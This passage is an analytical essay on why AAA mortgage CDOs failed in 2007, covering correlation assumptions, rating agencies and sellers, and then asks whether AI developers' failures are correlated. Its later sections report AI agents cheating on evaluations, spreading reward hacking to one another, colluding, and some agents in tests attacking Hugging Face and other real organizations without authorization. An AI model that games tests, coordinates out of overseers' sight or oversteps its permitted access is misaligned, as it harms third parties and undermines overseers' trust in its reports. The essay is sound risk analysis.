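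The simulation leaves out what mattered most in 2007, a national slump that hits all 40 pools at once, because every row of the table treats defaults in different pools as independent. Giving every pool the same common factor in Vasicek's model adds such a slump. If the latent correlation stays at its low baseline of 0.04, no bond and no first-round tranche becomes riskier, but the CDO-squared's middle tranche goes from practically no chance of loss to about 1.6 percent, roughly the risk of a BBB+ bond. The senior tranche's risk rises to about 0.6 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent over five years for a AAA bond in Fitch's figures. A correlation between loans too weak for most investors to notice is therefore enough to make both tranches lose their AAA ratings, provided that all the pools share its cause.

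### Bonds that fail at the worst time

Even a credit rating based on a correct estimate of the chance of loss does not show the conditions in which a bond's losses would occur. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) argues that this omission made senior tranches look better than they were.

Suppose two bonds each have a 1 percent chance of failing. The first, issued by an insurer, fails only if a particular hurricane strikes. The second fails only in the worst 1 percent of economic conditions. They deserve the same rating. But an investor can hold many bonds like the first, tied to different disasters, and expect only a few to fail in any year. The second fails when the investor's other assets have also lost value and cash is hardest to find. If a dollar in such a slump is worth three times as much to investors as a dollar on average, the second bond should pay three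 times as much extra interest as the first to cover the risk. Coval and colleagues call bonds of the second kind economic catastrophe bonds.

Pooling and tranching produce such bonds almost automatically. The senior tranche of a large pool fails only if the economy is bad enough to push losses above its cushion. Coval and colleagues prove that if an issuer adds bonds to a pool and adjusts the cushion to keep the chance of failure the same, the tranche becomes less valuable, because its failures shift from ordinary times to slumps while its rating stays the same. With an unlimited number of bonds, the tranche becomes a pure bet that the economy will not fall below a certain point, and no other bond with the same chance of failure is worth less.

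An issuer whose customers choose bonds by rating therefore has a reason to sell them this kind of bond, because it is the cheapest AAA bond to supply and the customers will pay the same price for it as for any other.

To test whether investors had overpaid, Coval and colleagues studied tranches of an index of investment-grade American companies. They used stock market options to estimate what investors were paying for protection against a crash of any given size. From 2004 to 2007, the senior tranches paid about as much extra interest as ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating. An investor could have earned four to five times as much by taking similar risks in the options market. The result held even when they ruled out a stock market fall of more than 60 percent over five years, so it did not depend on fear of a disaster outside American experience.

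The multiple of four to five is less certain than the argument behind it. It depends on the options being fairly priced and on a model that explained only about 30 percent of the weekly changes in the index's price. The test also used corporate debt, so it doesn't measure how badly investors mispriced mortgage CDOs. But the argument applies at least as strongly to mortgage CDOs, because their pools were large and depended heavily on one national housing market. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS held AAA tranches of these CDOs alongside other mortgage assets, and they all lost value together. Even if the agencies had estimated every correlation perfectly, they would have given the hurricane bond and the slump bond the same grade.

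## How much of the collapse the correlation assumption explains

The low correlations in the agencies' models explain much of why AAA mortgage CDOs failed, but much less of the wider crisis. MacKenzie cites an October 2008 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that put total losses at $1.4 trillion. Mortgage CDOs were the largest single category, at $290 billion, or about a fifth of the total.

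Even for mortgage CDOs, writers disagree about what caused the collapse. Some blame the Gaussian copula itself, and others blame a bad forecast of house prices. Still others blame rating agencies that wanted to please their customers, or sellers who exploited the ratings.

### The case against Li's formula

The best-known accusation came from the journalist Felix Salmon's *Wired* article, *Recipe for Disaster* (2009). Salmon argued that Li's copula had reduced the many relationships between borrowers to a single correlation number. Users estimated that number from the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default. These swaps had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared throughout that time, so the correlation looked low. Banks and rating agencies could then turn almost any pool of debt into AAA bonds.

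MacKenzie and Spears reply that the banks' heaviest users of the copula, who worked in derivatives departments and dealt mostly in CDOs of corporate debt, survived the crisis. Some of these departments lost a billion dollars or so, but global banks failed only with losses of roughly $20 billion to $50 billion. Losses on that scale came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments often handled with much less modeling. In 2009 one of the interviewers asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had no model of its own and didn't need one, because anyone could download a rating agency's software and check whether a planned deal would get a large enough AAA tranche.

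Salmon's account of the data doesn't fit mortgage CDOs either, because the agencies set their correlations for mortgage bonds by judgment or from rating changes, not from swap prices. Most of their software derived from CreditMetrics rather than Li's paper. By Witt's figures, switching to a copula in 2005 made Moody's stricter about the top tranches of BBB-type pools. A different formula with the same low correlations would probably have produced much the same ratings.

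Salmon was right that people could learn little about bad years from correlations estimated in good ones. The article also quotes Kai Gilkes, an analyst who had spent ten years at rating agencies, defending Li. Gilkes blamed the bankers who misinterpreted the model, and thought the real danger was that every trader had adopted it.

### A bad forecast of house prices

Perhaps the agencies and investors understood mortgages well enough but didn't expect house prices to fall. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues found in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008) that looser lending could not account for the defaults. The average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. They reasoned that anyone who put large sums into subprime loans in 2005 and 2006 must have believed either that house prices would hold up or that borrowers would keep paying if prices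 collapsed.

The evidence favors beliefs about house prices over the correlation assumption as an explanation for the collapse. According to a passage quoted in Econlib (2013), analysts at Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, estimated that subprime loans would lose 11.1 percent if house prices stayed flat and 17.1 percent if prices fell by 5 percent a year. Analysts at other banks made similar forecasts, which proved about as accurate once prices had fallen.

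Lehman's scenarios of flat or falling house prices implied large losses for CDOs built from BBB mortgage bonds. Dealers thought a subprime pool had to lose about 9 percent before its BBB− bonds lost any principal, which implies that surplus interest would absorb roughly the first 6 points of loss. In a pool built like New Century's, the BBB bonds would then absorb losses between about 9 and 12.5 percent. If house prices stayed flat, those bonds would lose around 60 percent of their principal, and if prices fell 5 percent a year, they would lose all of it. The pool's AAA bonds would lose nothing in either case. The same pattern later appeared in the market, where most AAA mortgage-backed securities held up and the CDOs built from BBB bonds did not.

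In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue that overoptimism about house prices explains the foreclosure crisis better than deceit by insiders does. Borrowers, investors and banks all shared that optimism, and the banks that had built the securities suffered some of the worst losses.

Their data also count against the idea that rising payments on loans like the 2/28 caused the defaults. Of the borrowers who lost their homes to foreclosure from 2007 to 2010, 84 percent still had their original monthly payment when they first fell behind, and only 12 percent had a higher one. Rates on subprime 2/28s made in January 2005 rose from 7.5 percent to 11.4 percent after two years, with no visible rise in delinquencies. Rates on those made in January 2007 did not rise, because benchmark rates had fallen, yet those loans performed much worse.

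### One missed shock, two wrong inputs

This explanation overlaps with the one based on the correlation assumption. It concerns the individual default probabilities, but an analyst who underestimates the chance of a common shock will misjudge both those probabilities and the correlation between defaults.

In the earlier example of ten loans, each loan had a 2 percent chance of default in a good year and a 32 percent chance in a bad one, and one year in ten was bad. Suppose an analyst knows both default rates but thinks that only one year in a hundred is bad. The analyst will calculate a default probability of 2.3 percent instead of the true 5 percent, and a default correlation of 0.04 instead of 0.17. The estimated chance that the senior claim loses money will be 0.41 percent, a tenth of the true 4.05 percent. Someone who later checked the inputs would find that the default probability and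 the correlation were both wrong, but both errors came from the analyst's single mistake about how often bad years occur.

There is no unique way to divide the blame between the default probability and the correlation. Suppose the analyst ignores bad years, and so assumes a default probability of 2 percent and a correlation of zero. The next table corrects each input separately and then both together. The third row depends on how defaults cluster, so it keeps the assumption that one year in ten is bad.

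| Default probability | Default correlation | Chance that the senior claim loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0 | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.10% |
| 2% | 0.17 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.17 | 4.05% |

Correcting the default probability first multiplies the estimated risk by 34, and correcting the correlation then multiplies it by 39. If the correlation is corrected first, that correction multiplies the estimate by about 360, and correcting the probability then multiplies it by less than 4. Any percentage of the collapse attributed to correlation therefore depends on which correction is made first, and that choice is arbitrary.

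The next table gives a more useful comparison, the size of the AAA tranche that each input would have allowed. It uses Vasicek's formula for a very large pool of BBB bonds and treats each default as a total loss, which is roughly what happens when such thin tranches default. A tranche counts as AAA if its chance of losing money is at most 0.19 percent, Fitch's ten-year figure for AAA corporate bonds.

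| Latent correlation between the bonds | AAA share, default probability 5% | AAA share, default probability 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14, the average in Moody's sample pool | 73% | 58% |
| 0.30, S&P's figure for bonds of the same type | 53% | 36% |
| 0.80, the CDO specialists' unpublished estimate | 2% | less than 1% |

Doubling the default probability shrinks the AAA tranche by between a fifth and a third at the correlations the agencies used. Raising the correlation to 0.80 removes nearly all of it. At a correlation of 0.30, the bonds would need a default probability of about 57 percent to shrink the tranche that much. Large AAA tranches in mortgage CDOs therefore depended more on the agencies' low correlations than on their low default probabilities, unless the specialists' crude estimate of 0.80 was far too high.

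### Rerating real deals with a hidden factor

Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, estimated the effect of omitting a common factor for 279 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004. They used the model from *Frailty Correlated Default*, in which borrowers share an influence that nobody can observe directly. For each CDO, they simulated defaults with and without this hidden factor and calculated how large the AAA tranche could safely have been in each case.

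With only observable causes of default, the paper's model allowed AAA tranches about 7 percentage points larger than the rating agency's model did, so the agency had been cautious by that standard. Adding the hidden factor made the model's AAA tranches 12 points smaller than the agency's.

One of the deals, Independence I, was a $300 million CDO from 2000 that held commercial and residential mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities and tranches of other CDOs. Its AAA tranche made up 74.5 percent of the deal, while the agency's model supported an AAA share of 70.8 percent and the hidden-factor model only 48.2 percent. By April 2009, Fitch and Moody's had downgraded the tranche to speculative grade.

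The study's wider predictions were weaker. Luo and his coauthors sorted the 103 CDOs backed by asset-backed securities into four groups by how much larger the agency's AAA tranche was than the one they had calculated themselves. Agencies later downgraded none of the AAA tranches in the safest group and 80 percent of those in the riskiest, but these groups contained only five and ten CDOs respectively. Most of the others fell into a single group, of which 46 percent were downgraded. The measure explained only 5 percent of the variation in how far ratings fell.

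The 12-point figure probably understates the problem for the mortgage CDOs that failed. Luo and colleagues took the hidden factor from a study of American companies, which are much less alike than BBB slices of similar mortgage pools. Their sample also ends before the 2005–2007 boom.

### Agencies that wanted the business

Issuers paid the rating agencies and could take a deal elsewhere if they disliked the rating. In Salmon's article, Gilkes explains why the agencies had not built in a cushion against falling house prices: "if they had, they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO." If that is true, the agencies assumed low correlations partly because of their incentives, so the correlation assumption and the incentives can't be fully separated as explanations of the collapse.

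An issuer might also shop for ratings, which means asking several agencies and using only the most generous rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of this by comparing tranches with one, two or three ratings among 30,499 held by mortgage CDOs, controlling for the type of security and when it was issued. Tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Among tranches first rated AAA, the difference was 13.8 points.

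The result depends heavily on the controls. Without them, the pattern reverses, and tranches with one rating were downgraded less often (12.8 percent) than those with three (21.8 percent). Only 1,858 tranches in the sample had a single rating, so an extra risk of 6.1 percentage points would account for about 113 of the 4,938 downgraded tranches, or 2 percent. Ratings shopping could have done more damage if issuers persuaded two agencies to relax their standards by threatening to drop one. But Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found in a different sample that the number of agencies made no clear difference once they controlled for the year of issue.

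Griffin and Tang's main evidence is data on 916 CDOs from one of the three large agencies, which they do not name. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's model supported as AAA with the share that actually received the rating. On average, the model supported 63.4 percent and the agency rated 75.5 percent AAA, a difference of 12.1 points. The agency added the most, 26.8 points, in the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the model supported 42.6 percent. It added practically nothing in the top fifth.

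Good reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance on the deal, explained almost none of the additions to the AAA share. CDOs with larger additions also had more downgrades later. The agency seems to have been working toward the AAA share that the market expected, although the data can't establish the analysts' motives.

The agency was also lenient about what counted as AAA. Until about April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA tranches met only its published standard for AA. This added another 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB under the agency's own model and standards. A few extra points can have such a large effect because they shrink the cushion, making the whole tranche more likely to lose money.

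For mortgage CDOs, however, the agency's discretion accounted on average for only 8.1 percentage points of the 79.8 percent AAA share. The agency's model alone would have supported nearly 72 percent. The agency's discretion made these deals more fragile, but most of the AAA share came from the model and its inputs.

### Sellers who searched for what the model missed

CDO sellers knew how the agencies' models worked and could test a pool before anyone rated it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still get a large enough AAA tranche. A third worked for a firm that sold such programs to investment banks.

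This kind of search can create the clustering that the model leaves out. Two BBB bonds can be equally likely to default but in different conditions, like the hurricane bond and the slump bond. If the model gives every pair of bonds the same correlation, it treats the two as interchangeable. But investors who fear a slump will demand more interest on the bond exposed to it, so a program that looks for the highest yield will fill the CDO with such bonds. An analyst who had correctly measured the average correlation among all BBB bonds would then still have underestimated the correlation among the bonds that sellers chose.

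Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, found strong evidence that sellers chose badly for their customers. They compared the securities in 528 CDOs with others from a database of more than 84,000. Among securities with the same initial rating, those in CDOs were later downgraded at least twice as severely. The securities in CDOs had also paid more interest from the start, but even with controls for yield and other visible features, their downgrades were 50 to 100 percent worse. This shows that CDOs attracted riskier bonds than their ratings implied. It doesn't directly show that sellers chose bonds that would fail together, because the study measured how severe the downgrades were, not how closely they clustered.

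Demand from CDOs also weakened a check on lending. The traditional buyers of the lower tranches of mortgage-backed securities had examined the underlying loans carefully, since they would be among the first to lose money. MacKenzie argues that CDOs sidelined these buyers and so made it easier for lenders to lower their standards. The assumption that BBB bonds would seldom fail together therefore helped create a market in which more of them were likely to fail, and to fail for the same reasons. MacKenzie and Spears call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes it less accurate.

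Earlier, rating models had the opposite effect on the pools. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite an account in which Moody's strict diversity score pushed CDO managers to buy securities from many sectors.

### Why doubters kept using the same model

Many bank modelers distrusted the Gaussian copula, but their doubts had little effect, partly because of pressure from bonuses and hedging and partly because traders needed a common way to negotiate deals. Two traders might agree on a complicated deal in the evening and find that prices had moved by morning. If they had agreed on an implied correlation of, say, 12 percent, and both used much the same model, they could put the new prices into it and adjust the deal fairly.

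Banks also checked their traders' prices against those of other banks. Each month, a service called Totem asked trading desks to price a set of hypothetical CDOs, then showed them the other desks' answers anonymously. Accountants and risk managers took a price close to the average as a good sign, and the easiest way to produce one was to use the standard model with the same inputs as everyone else. So a bank could employ many skeptical modelers and still make the same errors as its competitors.

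Goldman Sachs may have been a partial exception. It modeled mortgage CDOs with default probabilities and correlations taken from market prices, while other banks and the rating agencies relied on historical records from good years. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this partly explains why Goldman began betting against subprime mortgages in late 2006, but they could not test the idea because lawsuits kept them from interviewing the people involved. Benmelech and Dlugosz list $7.2 billion of crisis write-downs for Goldman, none of them on mortgage CDOs, compared with $55.4 billion for Citigroup. These figures fit the hypothesis, but Goldman could have avoided the losses for other reasons.

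### What changed afterwards

The banks kept the Gaussian copula, which matched market prices on most days once they had changed its recovery assumption. The CDO market had shrunk so much that few banks thought a new model was worth the cost of retraining their traders, accountants and risk managers. The Gaussian copula was still the standard when MacKenzie and Spears wrote in 2013.

In about April 2007, before the ratings collapsed, the rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study began holding most new CDOs to its published AAA standard. It kept using its earlier, looser standard to review older deals, and Griffin and Tang found no public announcement of the change.

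Congress focused on incentives, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it required lenders to keep part of the risk on many of the mortgages they sold. Foote and colleagues doubt that this would prevent another crisis, because lenders who expect house prices to rise will be happy to keep the risk, and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had already kept a great deal of it. Foote and colleagues would prefer a housing finance system that can withstand a large fall in prices, whether or not anyone expects one.

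### Which errors were about independence

The agencies' error about correlation was separate from their errors about default probability. Even if they had known the correct default probability of every bond, they would still have made the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs much too large, because they would still have expected BBB bonds from similar pools to fail at different times. They had assumed some correlation between the bonds, but too little.

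Overoptimism about house prices would have hurt investors even without tranches. An investor who bought an entire pool of subprime loans would not have needed to estimate correlation, but would still have expected too few defaults and paid too much. The agency could also have added to its model results and set a loose AAA standard with perfect estimates of correlation, so neither was a mistake about independence.

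Gaming contributed to both kinds of error. Sellers picked bonds that were riskier than their ratings, which made the estimates of each bond's default risk wrong, and bonds exposed to the same slump, which made the correlation estimates wrong. Better estimates of either would have protected investors only until sellers found the risks that the new estimates missed.

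## Whether AI developers' failures share causes

Mortgage bonds from different pools failed together because the borrowers behind them all depended on the same house prices. Their collapse is a warning about AI only if developers share causes of failure too. Several large studies have found that AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. There is much less evidence that the companies have serious failures together, and hardly any that their failures would become more closely linked in extreme conditions.

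### What developers have in common

The leading developers all build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so they could all learn an error that is common in that text. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that agreement between these models can look like confirmation when they are all wrong in the same way.

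Developers also use similar methods to make their models behave well, and a weakness in one of those methods could affect every company that relies on it. If developers use the same safety tests, a danger the tests miss will go unnoticed at every company. A danger is more likely to go unnoticed when one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

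Shared suppliers could also link developers' failures, since a badly configured test environment can cause trouble for every developer that uses it. Finally, competition gives every developer a reason to shorten its checks when a rival is about to release a better model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that pressure to move quickly may leave outside testers too little time to verify their results.

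These causes would act on different timescales. A flaw in shared training data resembles the lender's failure to check its borrowers' incomes, because it affects every model trained on that data until someone discovers it. A burst of competition is more like a bad year for the economy, which raises everyone's risk for a while and then passes.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent of the time on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13 percent of the time on the first and 33 percent on the second.

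Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference, raising agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points on the second leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more. The regression results imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

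Some links may also be hidden from outsiders. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

This measure is not the equivalent of default correlation. It starts from questions on which both models failed, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Goel and colleagues used a broader measure that counts agreement on all questions and subtracts what chance would produce. The subtraction matters because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure is

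κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Part of this similarity may come from the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give extreme values less weight. The paper lists three possible reasons: the models learned from similar text, the questions were misleading, or the answer key was wrong. Only the first would be a flaw in the models that also affects their other work. An incorrect answer key makes models that answer correctly appear to share errors. It could also explain some of the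 rise in similarity with accuracy, since faulty questions account for a larger share of the best models' recorded mistakes.

### When every model is wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. The main test gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems that called for a written answer. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all 67 failing on a given problem would have been less than one in 100 billion billion, even if every model had been wrong half the time.

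Chen then asked whether the correlations between pairs of models could explain the 5.2 percent, using the same Gaussian copula that banks had used for CDOs. Chen fitted the latent correlation of every pair to the data, and the copula predicted that all the models would be wrong on only 2.3 percent of problems. A copula with tail dependence predicted 2.6 percent, which was only a little closer.

An earlier version of the analysis found a 32-fold gap instead of a roughly twofold one because it confused two kinds of correlation. It used the average correlation between the models' yes-or-no errors, which was 0.53 and is the counterpart of default correlation. The copula formula requires the latent correlation, which averaged 0.78. Using the wrong one makes the copula look far worse than it is.

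Chen attributes the remaining gap to a common shock. Suppose every model fails on the same 5 percent of problems, and on the rest each model is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each model is then wrong on 24 percent of problems, and the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.17. Yet all 67 models fail together on 5 percent of problems. A Gaussian copula with the same error rate and correlation would put the chance of that at less than one in 100,000. The real gap was much smaller than in this example, but it grew with the size of the group, as a common shock would predict. There was no gap for two models, and for all 67 the observed rate of joint failure was about 2.5 times the prediction of a simple one-factor copula.

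The result rests on only 17 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and a handful of faulty answer keys would noticeably change the result. Chen found a similar gap on programming problems, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63.

The format of the questions also made a large difference. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of the same questions in their own words, every model got the same 10 wrong. With multiple choice, at least one model in a large group will usually guess right.

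That may be why *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the copula. It studied 12 models on multiple-choice medical questions, and a Gaussian copula was quite a good match for the number of models that were wrong at the same time. Given Chen's results, we would expect little or no gap with either a small group of models or a multiple-choice test.

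Models can choose the same wrong answers and still rarely all fail on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. Chen's experiments suggest another cause, that weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

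### Alignment methods with the same weak points

A shared weakness in alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, could matter much more than a shared mistake about Colombian law, which is unlikely to cause a disaster. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

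Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. Human feedback rewards a model for answers people rate highly. AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model.

The other four are less established. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers and trains a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

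| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai's table marks as vulnerable |
| --- | --- |
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
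| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit current training are cheap, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. In the table, iterated amplification has only two of the weaknesses and Scientist AI only one, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for them, because a company that did could fall behind its rivals. If they are right, competition is one reason developers' safety methods are so alike, in addition to putting pressure on developers directly.

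The table records the judgment of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory, and it is not always consistent with their text. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table. They also count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if it has any non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques can share a weakness without failing together. The study compares techniques rather than companies, so its results apply to several developers at once only to the extent that those developers rely on the same techniques. Dung and Mai do describe human feedback as a default ingredient in many companies' training.

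### Models that behave differently on the same test

The best evidence against treating all developers as one comes from tests of whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat by taking forbidden shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The next table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with figures from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

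| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Different failure rates don't prove independence. A safe loan and a risky one can both depend on house prices, and the few runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated may be ones in which most other models cheated too. But the difference in rates limits how strongly the failures can be correlated. All 20 models can have cheated together in at most 0.8 percent of cases. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated every time GPT-6.2 Astra did, the correlation between their failures, each scored yes or no, would be at most about 0.07.

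The three Google models also differ widely from one another, although they presumably have more in common than models from different companies. A developer can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, whatever causes it.

In other tests, AISI gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. Each model did so in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that a model's particular training has a large influence.

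Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found cheating in 21 of 22 models on another security benchmark. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more with them. A safeguard that works for one developer can therefore backfire for another, which is some evidence that the models don't all fail in the same way.

### Clusters of real incidents

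The clearest case of serious failures clustering happened inside a single company. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

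Common shock and contagion both seem to have contributed. Impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat, and contact let them recruit one another and share what they had learned. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 isn't a failure rate for agents in general, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the conversation.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the contagion of cheating between agents in experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and others saw an empty record. All then received a new problem with no record to copy from. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70 percent cheated again­st the new problem's rules, compared with 32 percent of the others. Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, a hidden common cause is unlikely to explain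 the difference. Such a cause is harder to rule out in studies of neighboring foreclosures.

Misbehavior could spread from one developer's agents to another's only if they had some form of contact, but the public internet may be enough. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left public messages and reusable accounts online, which later agents in the same test found and used. That route doesn't require the agents to come from the same company.

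The same report allows a small comparison between developers. AISI ran seven models on a difficult security exercise, with internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the other five models' 44 runs. Conditions were much the same for every model, yet one model accounted for most of the failures. However, most of the failures were also part of one connected series of events, so the difference between the models is less certain than the counts suggest.

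OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, and several other incidents came to light within weeks. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The following week OpenAI reported another case, which closely resembled Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access. AISI says its own arrangement, which has internet access and fewer safeguards, is common practice in the field.

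This is the strongest evidence that a shared cause has produced serious failures at more than one developer. But the cause was how the companies and their testers set up the tests, so the failures don't show that the models would fail together in ordinary use. The timing is also misleading. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* explains that Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure dates are therefore close together partly because one company's announcement prompted another to search. The law firm cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

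Anthropic's review also points to a difference from mortgages. A foreclosure can leave neighbors worse off, and it rarely helps them avoid foreclosure themselves. A developer that hears about a rival's accident can look for the same flaw in its own systems and fix it, if the accident leaves enough time.

### From test questions to disasters

There are hardly any past disasters from which to estimate how closely AI developers' failures are linked. Moody's had the same problem with mortgage bonds and used rating changes in place of defaults. Benchmark errors are a similar substitute, and researchers can collect millions of them, but a disaster at a company would also depend on what people were using the model for, how well the company was monitoring it and whether anyone stepped in. Chen's correlation of 0.53 describes errors on mathematics problems, so it would be a mistake to use it in a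 model of catastrophes.

The benchmark studies undermine the main reason for assuming independence, which is that separate companies, with separate staff and models, must have separate weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies had much in common, even in their mistakes, and that the developer's identity explained little of the similarity.

Cheating is probably a better guide to serious failures than wrong answers are. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause worse trouble when the stakes are high. An Anthropic study reported by InternetUA gives this view some support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. If small and large failures have the same source, Gray Swan's wide range of rates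 is a reason to expect developers to differ in serious failures too. The study does not test whether those failures would happen at the same time.

Benchmarks reveal even less about extreme conditions. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, which is weak evidence against the idea that dependence grows under stress. Chen's results show that whole groups of models fail together more often than the results for pairs would suggest, but they come from ordinary test problems and don't show that correlation rises when conditions get worse. Hard questions are also a poor substitute for the AI equivalent of a national fall in house prices, which would be a change that weakened many developers' safeguards at once, such as models becoming too capable for people to check their work. A test of today's models can't include that change if it hasn't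 happened yet.

Impossible tasks are the closest thing to a stress test so far. They preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI thinks its own incident happened partly because agents wrongly believed their tasks were impossible, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Those cases involved models from only two developers, and one developer's models were responsible for most of the misbehavior in AISI's test. The rating agencies had also seen subprime bonds survive one kind of stress, but they could learn little from it about how the bonds would perform if house prices fell nationally.

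## What clustered failures do to an estimate of AI risk

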